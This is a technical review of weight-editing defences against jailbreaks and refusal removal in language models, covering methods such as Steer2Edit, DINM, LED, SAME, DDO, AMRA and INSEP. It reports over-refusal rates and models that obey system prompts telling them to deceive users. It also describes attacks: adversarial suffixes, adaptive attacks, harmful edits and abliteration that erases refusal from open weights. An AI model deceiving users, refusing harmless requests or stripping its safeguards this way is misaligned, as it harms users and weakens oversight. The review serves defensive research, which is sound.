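Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They attacked the models with GCG suffixes and with ADV-LLM, a stronger method that trains a language model to produce suffixes. They measured the share of responses that were refusals, so a useless answer that wasn't a refusal counted against the defence even though the attack had failed. They measured general ability as each model's average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

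The researchers plotted refusals against accuracy as they increased each steering method's strength, and more refusal eventually lowered accuracy. At similar accuracy, Llama-2 refused more attacks with Steer2Edit than with any of the three main steering methods. On Mistral, Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition came close to matching Steer2Edit. With Steer2Edit's best setting, Mistral refused 75.2% of GCG prompts and 71.1% of ADV-LLM prompts, with an average accuracy of 40.2%.

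The group also compared Steer2Edit on Llama-2 with two finer-grained steering methods, ITI and AUSteer, which act on selected heads or individual activations. The table includes AlphaEdit as well, which the group adapted from editing facts to editing refusal.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG prompts refused | ADV-LLM prompts refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.0% | 29.8% | 35.5% |
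| AlphaEdit | 69.6% | 30.9% | 35.0% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 81.6% | 59.4% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 83.9% | 70.6% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, setting with most refusals | 81.9% | 93.0% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 95.1% | 81.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit offers the best trade-off here if stopping attacks matters most, but it lowered accuracy by about a fifth. AUSteer's balanced setting kept slightly more accuracy. AlphaEdit had almost no effect. It edited a single MLP layer and had to leave the activations for harmless prompts unchanged. Sun and colleagues consider these constraints too restrictive for refusal.

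The loss of accuracy varied a lot between models. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, the average refusal rate under the two attacks rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, and accuracy on school mathematics nearly halved. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model that also accepts images, the refusal rate rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. So newer models won't necessarily lose as much accuracy as the Llama-2 models did.

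Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal using about 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that safety-trained models often refuse. Unedited Llama-2-7B already refused 60.1% of them, and Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%. With Steer2Edit, the model refused 88.1% of the attacks on average, compared with 60.5% under ordinary steering with about the same over-refusal rate (65.8%). This is good evidence that the edit does more than raise the refusal signal for every request. Still, a model that wrongly refuses two thirds of these prompts would frustrate anyone who often asks about such subjects.

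In one control experiment, the group tested whether the input pattern matters by replacing $k_i$ with the component's average input, which makes the edit act on nearly all inputs, as steering does. On Llama-2, the average refusal rate stayed at about 88%, but accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. On Mistral, refusals rose by about four points and accuracy fell by about six. Matching the edit to the component's contribution therefore seems to protect general ability more than it improves resistance to attacks.

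Steer2Edit's strongest edits were in a few attention heads, mostly in later layers. This seems to conflict with LED, where training late layers worked poorly. One explanation is that Steer2Edit averages activations over the words of the answer, so its vectors may partly represent the wording of a refusal, which late layers help to produce. The methods also differ in that Steer2Edit amplifies heads that already contribute to refusal, while LED trains whole layers to produce new refusals.

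### Editing what neurons respond to

*Model Surgery* (2024) also uses a direction in activation space, but applies it to different weights. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that detects a behaviour from the model's activations, then uses it to shift selected gate vectors in the MLP blocks. Each neuron's gate vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming activation. In a 32-layer model, the method edits 512 of the 11,008 gate vectors in each layer, or about 67 million weights in total.

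If the shift adds $a$ times the probe $p$ to a gate vector, the neuron's gate input changes by $a\,(p \cdot x)$. In the notation for ROSI and Steer2Edit, the probe is the input pattern $u$, and the selected neurons take the place of the output direction $r$. *Model Surgery* changes what neurons respond to, whereas ROSI and Steer2Edit change what components write to the residual stream. *Model Surgery* can therefore use a probe for harmfulness without assuming that the same vector produces a refusal, though the selected neurons must have a suitable effect on the answer.

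*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a small part of the model's activations at run time instead of editing its weights, so an operator can change the balance between safety and usefulness without producing a new version of the model. Weight edits like ROSI fix the strength of the change in advance, but they work with standard software for running models.

### Masking weights instead of adding a direction

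Another way to make a model resist harmful instructions is to weaken whatever makes it obey them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, did this for orders to lie and orders to give sexist answers. For lying, they paired requests for false answers with requests for truthful answers to the same 25 questions. For each input to a weight matrix, they measured the average activity under the false-answer requests, $n_j^F$, and under the truthful ones, $n_j^T$. Apart from a constant factor, the score of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is

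$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\big(n_j^F - 2.7\,n_j^T\big)$$

An input gives a positive score only if it is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is told to lie as when it is told to be truthful. If its activity is 6 under the first instruction and 2 under the second, the bracket is 6 − 2.7 × 2 = 0.6. If the activities are 4 and 2, the bracket is −1.4. The researchers select the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and shrink them, delete them or reverse their signs, whichever works best in validation. This selection, called a mask, needs no refusal direction, and the resulting change is generally not rank-one.

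In the main experiment, they tested the masks on five models from 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 8 billion weights. On LIARS' BENCH, where a system prompt tells the model to deceive the user, Llama-3.1-8B answered honestly 31.0% of the time before the edit and 87.7% afterwards. Steering based on the same kind of prompts reached 83.3%. The edit beat steering on all five models, by 3.3 to 18.7 percentage points. The paper reports averages of 84.9% for the edit and 78.7% for steering, but the individual results average 87.2% and 78.1%, possibly because the reported averages include a smaller OLMo model used in the paper's other experiments.

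The edit's advantage over steering was clearer when the order to lie came in a new form. In a separate test of four models, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built each intervention from one prompt format and tested it on others, such as multiple-choice questions or an order inside a retrieved document. On new formats with a single exchange, the models answered honestly 95.8% of the time with the edit and 83.4% with steering. In conversations with several turns, the rates were 73.6% and 69.5%, and the edited Phi-4-mini and Falcon3-3B were less honest than the unedited models. The researchers note that they steered one layer but edited many, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing weights is better than changing activations.

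The edit reduced the average rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Using a system prompt to tell the model to be fair worked nearly as well, at 30.2%, and combining the two reduced the rate to 11.9%.

### What the masks cost fiction

The same edit interfered with legitimate requests for false statements. The researchers gave the models 150 requests for a story in which a character asserts a false claim, a role play as someone who believes it, or a scenario that assumes it. Compliance fell by 29 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 8 to 12 points in three other models. The edited models seldom refused. When they failed to comply, they usually wrote something but corrected the false claim or had the character admit it was false. In role play, Llama's compliance fell from 98% to 54%. Steering reduced Llama's overall compliance by 33 points, slightly more than the edit did, but reduced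 no other model's by more than 4.

This side effect arises because the masks evidently respond to any request for a false statement, whatever its purpose. Masks derived from requests for wrong answers in fiction reduced lying by 22.2 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for masks derived from explicit orders to lie. The edit also made models worse at following other instructions. It lowered scores on IFEval, which checks whether an answer has the requested format, by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 2.0 for steering. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell by about 8 points with either method.

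### An order to lie is not a jailbreak

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested whether models obey an open instruction to misbehave. The unedited Llama obeyed most orders to lie even when they contained no disguise or optimised text, so there was usually no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. A model can also resist an order to lie by telling the truth, whereas it has to decline a request for malware.

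The results may still be relevant to some jailbreaks. Role play works partly because the model has learned to follow instructions, so a mask that weakened the model's response to the fictional framing might leave the refusal intact. The pairs for such a mask would have to include legitimate fiction among the desirable examples, or the edit would probably treat a novelist's request like the jailbreak.

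## Do the gains survive harder tests?

Many of the gains shrink under harder tests. Dong and colleagues retested DINM, which trains one matrix on one example, and found that several edited models had stopped giving harmful answers largely because they had stopped writing coherent text. LED, which trains a few chosen layers, reduced usefulness far more when a rival group rebuilt it than in its developers' tests. Later edits unrelated to safety can also make a model refuse less, although editing in harmless facts mostly has a small effect.

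### Safe because it means nothing

DINM's developers used a classifier to decide whether each answer was safe. The classifier accepts an apology with a reason, but it also accepts "Car. Car. Car. Car", which Dong and colleagues give as an example of an edited model's output. They call this pseudo-detoxification, an apparent safety gain that comes from the edited model producing repetitive or meaningless text.

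To detect repetition, they wrote a program that flags an answer if a single token dominates it, if repeated phrases fill most of it, or if it ends in a loop of nearly identical tokens. The program catches only extreme repetition, so other kinds of nonsense still pass. They counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Suppose an edited model gives 50 answers, of which 2 are unsafe, 40 are repetitive and 8 are refusals. A safety classifier would put its success rate at 96%, but the stricter count would put it at 16%.

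One study applied DINM to six chat models released from 2023 to 2025: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. On 50 items from SafeEdit, unsafe answers almost disappeared. But most of the models repeated themselves badly, and Llama-3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

Repetition may account for part of the high defence rate originally reported for DINM on Mistral-7B. The retest can't show how much, because the edits in the original study and the retest may have differed in strength.

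### How hard to edit

The amount of repetition depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and on the number of steps. For the 50-item test, Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and ten steps. They also tried four other rates, with 1 to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally led to fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. At high rates, Mistral gave hardly any unsafe answers but repeated itself constantly. At low rates, its unsafe answers declined slowly and levelled off with many remaining.

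The researchers later chose the settings that gave each model the fewest failures. For Llama-3, Mistral and Ministral, the best learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of the rate that had made their output almost entirely repetitive. The 50-item result therefore exaggerates the repetition a careful user of DINM would see. But a developer who tuned the method by attack success alone would tend to choose the higher rates, because the unsafe answers disappear at those rates.

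Careful tuning on SafeEdit didn't always carry over to new data, either. Some models did much worse in English when 40 of the 100 test items came from another collection.

FT-M, the other method in the study, trains weights on safe responses without DINM's procedure for finding a toxic layer. It showed the same trade-off and made even Qwen2-7B repetitive, so Qwen2's good result with DINM depends on the method as well as the model.

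### Cheap checks for a broken model

Editing researchers had seen this kind of damage before. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J a single fact, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text, and it scored little better than guessing on three standard tests.

The usual checks on an edit can miss such a collapse. The table compares two edits, each of which wrote a false fact into GPT-2 XL. The locality test checks whether the model still recalls an unrelated fact, the fluency score measures how varied the model's word sequences are, and PIQA is a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning.

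| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Locality test | Fluency score | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, not Apple, makes Motion | Passed | 612 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University is in Toronto | Failed | 643 | 68 | 70.8% |

The first edit ruined the model, which then did little better than chance on PIQA. The edited model still passed the locality test, and its fluency score was only slightly lower.

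Perplexity shows the difference clearly. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the text. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Across three models, Yang and colleagues found that higher perplexity went with lower test scores, and a sample of 50 sentences was enough for a quick check.

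The same check would be an easy precaution after a refusal edit. But it would miss a model that writes normally on ordinary text and repeats itself only under attack, so someone also has to read the model's answers to the attacks.

### Ten edits in one model

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) recommends model editing for urgent safety patches between slower rounds of safety training, and describes such patches as preserving the model's general stability. A developer who followed this advice would accumulate edits in one model. DINM's original tests didn't cover accumulated edits, because its developers restored the original weights after each edit.

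Dong and colleagues used DINM to edit each model on ten unsafe items, one at a time, and tested it on all ten after every edit. If the edits didn't interfere with each other, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

| Model | Result as the edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Early edits helped, even with items not yet edited, but results worsened after eight |
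| Ministral-8B | Little repetition, but more unsafe answers |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | Severe repetition |

Ministral stayed coherent but became less safe, which suggests that the edits interfered with one another. In the three models at the bottom, the damage from each edit may instead have added up.

The researchers tested only ten items in one random order, and they acknowledge that a different order might give different results. They argue that a robust method shouldn't depend on the order. That is fair, but it also means that Llama-2's success in a single order is weak evidence that DINM is reliable even on that model.

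Llama-2 is also the model on which DELMAN made four consecutive edits without losing the protection from earlier ones. That result may partly reflect how well Llama-2 tolerates editing, so it would be worth repeating on Llama-3 or Mistral. Difficult factual edits also accumulate badly. When Yang and colleagues applied a series of edits that had each caused trouble alone, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within a few dozen edits.

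### Editing in nine languages

To test whether the protection holds outside English, Dong and colleagues translated 100 items into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first edited and tested each model in the same language. DINM worked consistently only in Qwen2-7B. In other models, its protection was much weaker, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages.

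They then edited the models in English and tested them in the other languages. For most models, the protection transferred poorly, and Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the main exception. The study gives exact counts for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese:

| Unsafe answers out of 100, Qwen2-7B | Unedited | DINM | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and tested in English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Edited and tested in Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
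| Edited in English, tested in Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

Surprisingly, editing with FT-M in Chinese hardly made the model safer in Chinese, while editing in English halved its unsafe Chinese answers. This doesn't fit the researchers' general conclusion that FT-M's effects show little sign of transferring between languages. They tuned FT-M on SafeEdit's English items, so the settings may have been too weak for Chinese. Another possibility is that English refusals are easier to strengthen. In the ROSI experiments, an English vector likewise improved Yi-6B's refusals in Arabic more than an Arabic vector did.

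Transfer is poor in most other models, even though the refusal direction carries over well between languages in which a model reliably refuses. DINM trains a matrix on one English prompt instead of targeting that direction, and the matrix may learn to respond to features that the translated prompt lacks.

### What the retest left out

Dong and colleagues describe DINM as the only editing method they know of that was designed for detoxification. They didn't test LED, DELMAN, or edits that strengthen a refusal direction, such as ROSI and Steer2Edit. Pseudo-detoxification could affect some of these methods more than others. Steer2Edit counted refusals instead of safe answers, so repetitive text could not have raised its scores. DELMAN used a classifier that looks for harmful content and would probably have counted repetitive text as a failed attack. The edited models' high MT-Bench scores make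 a general collapse unlikely, but MT-Bench doesn't test how a model writes under attack.

The study also does not test for over-refusal, so Qwen2-7B's coherent answers could include refusals of harmless requests. Its newest model, Qwen3-8B, dates from 2025. The study reports no results on how an edit affects a model's written-out reasoning, which matters for newer systems that reason at length before they answer.

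### Two verdicts on LED

Researchers disagree about how much LED reduces a model's usefulness. Zhao and colleagues, who developed it, found that it barely lowered MT-Bench scores, but Wang and colleagues found large losses when they compared it with their own method, DELMAN.

| MT-Bench, before → after LED | LED's developers | DELMAN's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.55 → 6.48 | 6.89 → 5.80 |
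| Mistral-7B | 7.26 → 7.08 | Not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | Not tested | 6.77 → 3.70 |

The choice of model explains some of the difference. The largest loss was in Vicuna, for which LED's developers reported no usefulness scores. Vicuna also seems easier to damage with this kind of training. When Wang and colleagues trained the models with LoRA on the same 200 harmful requests, Vicuna's score fell to 5.64, while Llama-2's stayed almost the same at 6.90.

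But the choice of model can't explain the gap for Llama-2, which lost 0.07 points in one paper and 1.09 in the other. Both groups trained the same six layers and aimed at the same three late layers. Scoring differences don't seem to be the main reason either, because both groups also tested SafeDecoding's released version of Llama-2 and got fairly close losses of 0.56 and 0.72 points.

The most likely cause is therefore how each group carried out the LED training. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description because, they say, its developers had provided no official code. The LED paper does link to a code repository, though it may not have been available or complete at the time. LED's developers trained on 200 requests from a 2023 competition, while the rebuilt version used 200 from HarmBench, with refusals written by GPT-4. Neither set included harmless requests with helpful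 answers, which would have discouraged the model from refusing too much. Without them, a modest difference in learning rate could have had a large effect.

The LED-edited Vicuna kept most of its ability on some tasks. It answered 76.0% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, compared with 77.7% before the edit, and did nearly as well as the original in dialogue and summarising. Wang and colleagues attribute its low MT-Bench score to the test's multi-turn conversations, and found it particularly weak at reasoning, writing and role play. Over-refusal could produce the same pattern, because a model can decline to write a story more easily than it can decline to pick yes or no. Repetition in long answers could also produce it. We could distinguish these explanations by reading the model's answers, but not from the scores alone.

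Each group also had a reason to prefer its own result, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. The question won't be settled until an outside group runs the original LED code on both models.

### How a test can flatter a defence

Every published score depends on which prompts the researchers chose and how they judged the answers. For example, suppose an edit makes a model refuse every prompt longer than 100 words. The attack success rate for long role-play templates would be zero, and a test of over-refusal that used short questions would show no problem. But the model couldn't summarise a contract, and a short jailbreak would still work.

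Pseudo-detoxification shows that some of the problem comes from the models used as judges. Dong and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge after GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku often declined to assess harmful text. Two human annotators agreed with Gemini on 95% to 98% of answers. But these answers came from Qwen2-7B, chosen because it repeated itself least, so the check doesn't show how well Gemini handles degenerate text.

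Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also overstate the gains. An attack suffix is optimised for one model's weights, so any change to those weights might stop it from working, even if the optimiser could quickly find another. *EVA* addressed this by rerunning three attacks on its edited models, and most of the protection held. That is the clearest adaptive test of a jailbreak edit, but the attacks were standard ones. DINM, LED, DELMAN, ROSI and Steer2Edit also relied on standard attacks or existing prompt collections, and none reports an attack designed around a known weakness of the edit, such as DELMAN's dependence on particular words.

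*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks raised success rates against two prompt-based defences from as little as 1% to over 95%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites studies in which such attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against twelve jailbreak defences and over 50% of the time against eight defences meant to stop hidden instructions. These figures concern defences in general and can't be applied directly to weight edits, but they show that a low success rate for fixed attacks may be weak evidence of robustness. Even without an adaptive attacker, a defence can become less effective as people invent new prompts. *DoubtProbe* (2026) notes this problem in defences that work well on attacks resembling their training data.

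Without an over-refusal test, it is hard to tell whether a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests. MT-Bench and school mathematics tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so a model could refuse most such requests and still score well. Of the main editing methods, only Steer2Edit came with a large over-refusal test.

*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) argues that earlier editing methods struggle to reduce toxicity without harming general ability. Its method, ToxEdit, keeps both the original and the edited version of an MLP block. A detector reads the model's activations and sends the input through the edited block only if it finds signs of toxicity. This should protect ordinary requests, but the method depends on the detector's accuracy. Persuasive jailbreaks often make a harmful request look harmless in the activations, so the detector might send it through the original block.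 ToxEdit also needs routing code while the model runs, so the edited weights alone don't provide its protection.

### Later edits can weaken safety

A developer who has protected a model against jailbreaks may still want to update its facts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, tested whether factual edits weaken the safety of ordinary chat models. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the neuron-level method NSE to write false but harmless facts into Llama-3-8B one after another, and measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful questions. Before any edits, 12.3% of the answers were unsafe.

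| Facts edited in Llama-3-8B | Unsafe answers, MEMIT | NSE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| 2,500 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 17.9% |

Except with AlphaEdit, the effect was small until the model had been edited thousands of times. Results were similar in Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. After 3,500 edits, its rate of unsafe answers had risen from 9.7% to 17.4% with NSE, but only to 10.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit had broken the model by then. A rise of one or two points could be chance, so the evidence against MEMIT is weak.

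Harmful edits did far more damage. The group paired harmful instructions with compliant replies and mixed some of these pairs into 1,000 otherwise harmless edits. With 50 harmful edits, MEMIT's rate in Llama-3 rose from 12.4% to 25.9%, and with 500 it reached 55.4%.

Here, too, a damaged model could look safe. With AlphaEdit, Qwen3-4B gave 53.6% unsafe answers when 200 of the 1,000 edits were harmful, but only 31.0% when 500 were. With 500 harmful edits, its MMLU score was 35%, compared with 47% when none were harmful, and it had begun to give vague replies that counted as safe.

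### A remedy built into the edit

Wang and colleagues propose a factual editing method, also called SAME, that tries to preserve refusal. They ran the same harmful questions through a model twice, once with an instruction to refuse anything harmful and once with an instruction to respond. From the two sets of activations, they fitted a linear map $T$ that turns the activation for answering into the activation for refusing. For any activation $h$, the safety direction is

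$$d(h) = \frac{T(h) - h}{\lVert T(h) - h \rVert}$$

Unlike a difference-in-means, this direction can vary from one activation to another.

SAME uses the direction twice. First, it searches for a change $\Delta h$ to the activation that makes the new fact $o^*$ probable and also moves towards safety:

$$\Delta h^* = \arg\max_{\Delta h} \big[\log P_{h + \Delta h}(o^*) + \alpha\, \Delta h \cdot d(h)\big]$$

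Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0), and the changes (0.5, 2) and (-0.5, 2) make the fact equally probable. SAME favors (0.5, 2) because that change adds to the safety component, while (-0.5, 2) reduces it.

It then computes the weight change with a formula similar to DELMAN's:

$$\Delta W = \Big(R + \frac{\beta}{2}\, d\Big) K^T \Pi\, \big(K K^T \Pi + K_p K_p^T \Pi + I\big)^{-1}$$

As before, $K$ holds the new keys and $R$ is the gap between the desired and current outputs. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the safety direction, which is used only at the last edited layer. The matrix $\Pi$ restricts the edit to input patterns that matter little for both Wikipedia text and harmful questions the model already refuses. If the refused questions used only the first entry of a key, $\Pi$ would stop the edit from changing the output for the key (1, 0).

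With harmless facts, SAME kept Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers between 12.0% and 12.6% throughout the 2,500 edits. Its results with harmful edits varied more between models. When half of the 1,000 edits were harmful, Qwen3-4B gave 16.7% unsafe answers and Llama-3 gave 43.7%. In another test, with 100 harmful edits, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 9.7% to 10.6%, while Llama-3's more than doubled, from 12.3% to 25.7%. The group described the resulting models as very close to the originals, which is true of Qwen3-4B but not of Llama-3.

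The safety direction's contribution is also unclear. With 200 harmful edits in 1,000, Qwen3-4B's rate of unsafe answers was 10.6% under SAME, 13.3% under SAME without the direction in either step, and 53.6% under AlphaEdit. Most of the improvement over AlphaEdit must therefore have come from something else, probably $\Pi$. The direction mattered more in Llama-3, where leaving it out raised the rate from 31.7% to 42.0%.

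The group also tested each edited model in 82 role-play conversations, in which an attacking model adjusted its requests over up to ten rounds. When 200 of the 1,000 edits were harmful, 51 of the attacks succeeded after AlphaEdit, 17 after either MEMIT or NSE, and 2 after SAME. The paper gives no result for an unedited model, so we can't tell how many of the 17 successful attacks after MEMIT were due to the editing.

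In one test on Qwen3-4B, SAME's edits carried over to paraphrased questions 87.8% of the time, compared with about 94% for the other methods. Wang and colleagues warn that SAME may not stop someone from inserting dangerous false information, such as bad medical advice, because such statements can look harmless to the model.

The study edited facts in ordinary chat models, so it doesn't show how factual edits would affect a model already edited to resist jailbreaks. The factual edits changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, and DELMAN edits layers 7 and 8 of Llama-2-7B, so a later factual edit could alter the matrices that contain the defence. SAME might prevent this if $\Pi$ also covered the jailbreak prompts the model had been edited to refuse.

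## Can edits make refusal harder to remove from open models?

Several defences from 2026 protect open models against the simplest way of removing refusal, at least in tests on models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They are much less effective against attackers who adapt. The defences that researchers tested against further training gave almost no protection from it.

### Prompt attacks and weight tampering

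A jailbreak prompt changes only the model's input, so the model still refuses plain harmful requests. A company that hosts the model can also filter prompts or close an attacker's account. Someone who downloads the weights can change the model itself so that it answers those plain requests. They can work offline for as long as they like and share the result. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 open models with altered safety behaviour in public repositories.

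Abliteration, as users call it, takes the least compute of any form of tampering. It makes Arditi and colleagues' erasure of the refusal direction permanent, and it needs a good estimate of that direction but no training. Three recent defences are designed to make the estimate inaccurate.

All three have to be in place before the first release because, as Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who has the original model can tamper with that instead. The test models' original weights are already public, so the results don't show how to protect those models now, only what their developers could have done before release.

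### Adding a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a second, larger signal that appears mainly on harmful requests. It does this by rewriting a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each one reads the strength of the refusal signal, $a$, and adds to the residual stream

$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

where $u$ is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. With $s$ and $\beta$ both 1, a refusal signal of 3 produces a decoy of about 8.6, while a signal of 0.5 produces only about 0.16.

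Suppose the first number in an activation measures refusal and the second measures the decoy, and that harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (3, 8.6). The difference-in-means direction then points mostly along the decoy. Erasing that direction from an activation that contains refusal but no decoy, (3, 0), leaves about (2.7, -0.9), so most of the refusal signal remains.

However, erasing the same direction from (3, 8.6) leaves (0, 0). The defence therefore seems to need the mixture of refusal and decoy to vary between prompts, tokens or layers. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal, but erasing a direction with a small overlap can still remove refusal completely. That may be why random decoys did so little. After the simple removal attack, Llama-3-8B answered 85.1% of harmful requests without a defence and 72.3% with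 random decoys. The group reduced this to 1.8% by optimising the decoys against a simulated attack, while also training them to preserve refusals and ordinary answers.

DDO counts as an edit because it freezes the original model while optimising the decoys, then writes them into selected weights. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU. The table gives results for six models released between 2023 and 2025.

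| Undefended → DDO | Harmful requests answered after simple removal | MT-Bench, before any attack | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% → 1.8% | 7.89 → 7.38 | 94.8% → 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% → 5.0% | 7.92 → 7.78 | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% → 8.0% | 6.78 → 7.15 | 94.8% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 8.35 → 8.43 | 80.4% → 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% → 0.0% | 7.51 → 7.51 | 94.0% → 92.0% |
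| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% → 2.0% | 7.78 → 7.78 | 96.8% → 90.8% |

These results are strong for a defence that takes so little compute, but the defence is less effective against stronger attacks. An automated tool that searches for the most effective weight change made the defended Llama-3-8B answer 18.0% of harmful requests, compared with 88.7% for the undefended model. With RepBend, a defence that retrains the model, the figure was 1.3%.

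An attacker who repeated the removal for up to eight rounds, adapting each time, made the DDO model answer 65% of harmful requests at worst. The corresponding figures were 58% for RepBend and 60% for ReFAT, which removes the refusal signal during training. This test used a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, while the 1.8% figure came from a version with a single decoy per layer. More groups make each decoy weaker. In another experiment, going from one group to four raised the simple attack's success rate from 10% to 27%, so a developer would have to choose which attacker to prepare for.

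### Disguising the refusal signal

Truong's method, AMRA, is a direct edit with no gradient training. In selected layers, it changes each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + (A - R)^T R\,W$$

The rows of $R$ are the main directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the matrix's output, and the rows of $A$ are small random vectors called aliases. Suppose $R$ is (1, 0), $A$ is (0.1, -0.2) and the original output is (4, 1). The edit subtracts the refusal signal, (4, 0), and adds four times the alias, (0.4, -0.8), which gives (0.4, 0.2). A second edit adjusts the later matrices that take the residual stream as input, so that they produce roughly the same output from (0.4, 0.2) as they did from (4, 1).

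The later layers can use the alias only if it still differs between harmful and harmless requests, so an attacker who estimates the direction again on the edited model could, in principle, find that difference too. Muhamed and colleagues did not test AMRA, but they saw this happen with a simpler edit that rotated the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B. After the attacker estimated the direction again, the model answered 68% of harmful requests.

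Truong did re-estimate the direction after the edit, but tried only one type of removal attack. AMRA raised the post-attack refusal score from 5.69 to 7.85 on Llama-3-8B and from -16.01 to -1.31 on Gemma-2-9B. Truong does not define the scale of this score, so the gains can't be read as percentages.

The larger gain also doesn't mean better protection. Gemma's score fell from 7.12 before the attack to -1.31, so the attack still did a lot of damage. The undefended Llama only fell from 10.03 to 5.69, which suggests that the attack was weak on that model and left little for a defence to prevent.

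AMRA lowered Llama's scores only slightly, from 70.2% to 68.8% on school mathematics and by about a third of a point on MMLU. Gemma's scores fell more, from 56.2% to 33.6% on mathematics and from 74.1% to 69.3% on MMLU. Truong attributes this to the larger edit that the search selected for Gemma.

### Making the two kinds of request overlap

INSEP trains the model instead of calculating an edit. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, freeze the original weights and train a small LoRA adapter. At each step they compute the difference-in-means, measure each activation's position $p$ along it, and calculate the separability of harmful and harmless prompts:

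$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

If the averages are 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separability is 9/2, or 4.5. Moving the averages to 2.2 and 2 reduces it to 0.02. Training lowers this number on the prompts that are currently easiest to separate. Other parts of the loss preserve the original model's refusals and helpful answers, and train the edited model to refuse even when its reply already begins with an affirmative phrase.

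The defended model must still represent harmfulness in some way, or it couldn't refuse harmful prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one along the usual refusal direction 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. Along a different direction, the harmful prompt still scored higher 99.9% of the time after training. But erasing that direction hardly weakened refusal in the defended model, so it probably reflects the prompt's subject more than the decision to refuse.

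### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison so far. They trained or edited eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using INSEP and six earlier defences, and tried four weight-editing attacks and one that forces an affirmative opening. A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. The overall score was

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \text{share of MMLU retained}$$

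Directness is the share of answers that address the question, so a model can't score well by producing nonsense or evading every request. The share of MMLU retained can't exceed 1. The table shows averages over the models.

| Defence | Mean harm | Overall score, average attack | Overall score, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
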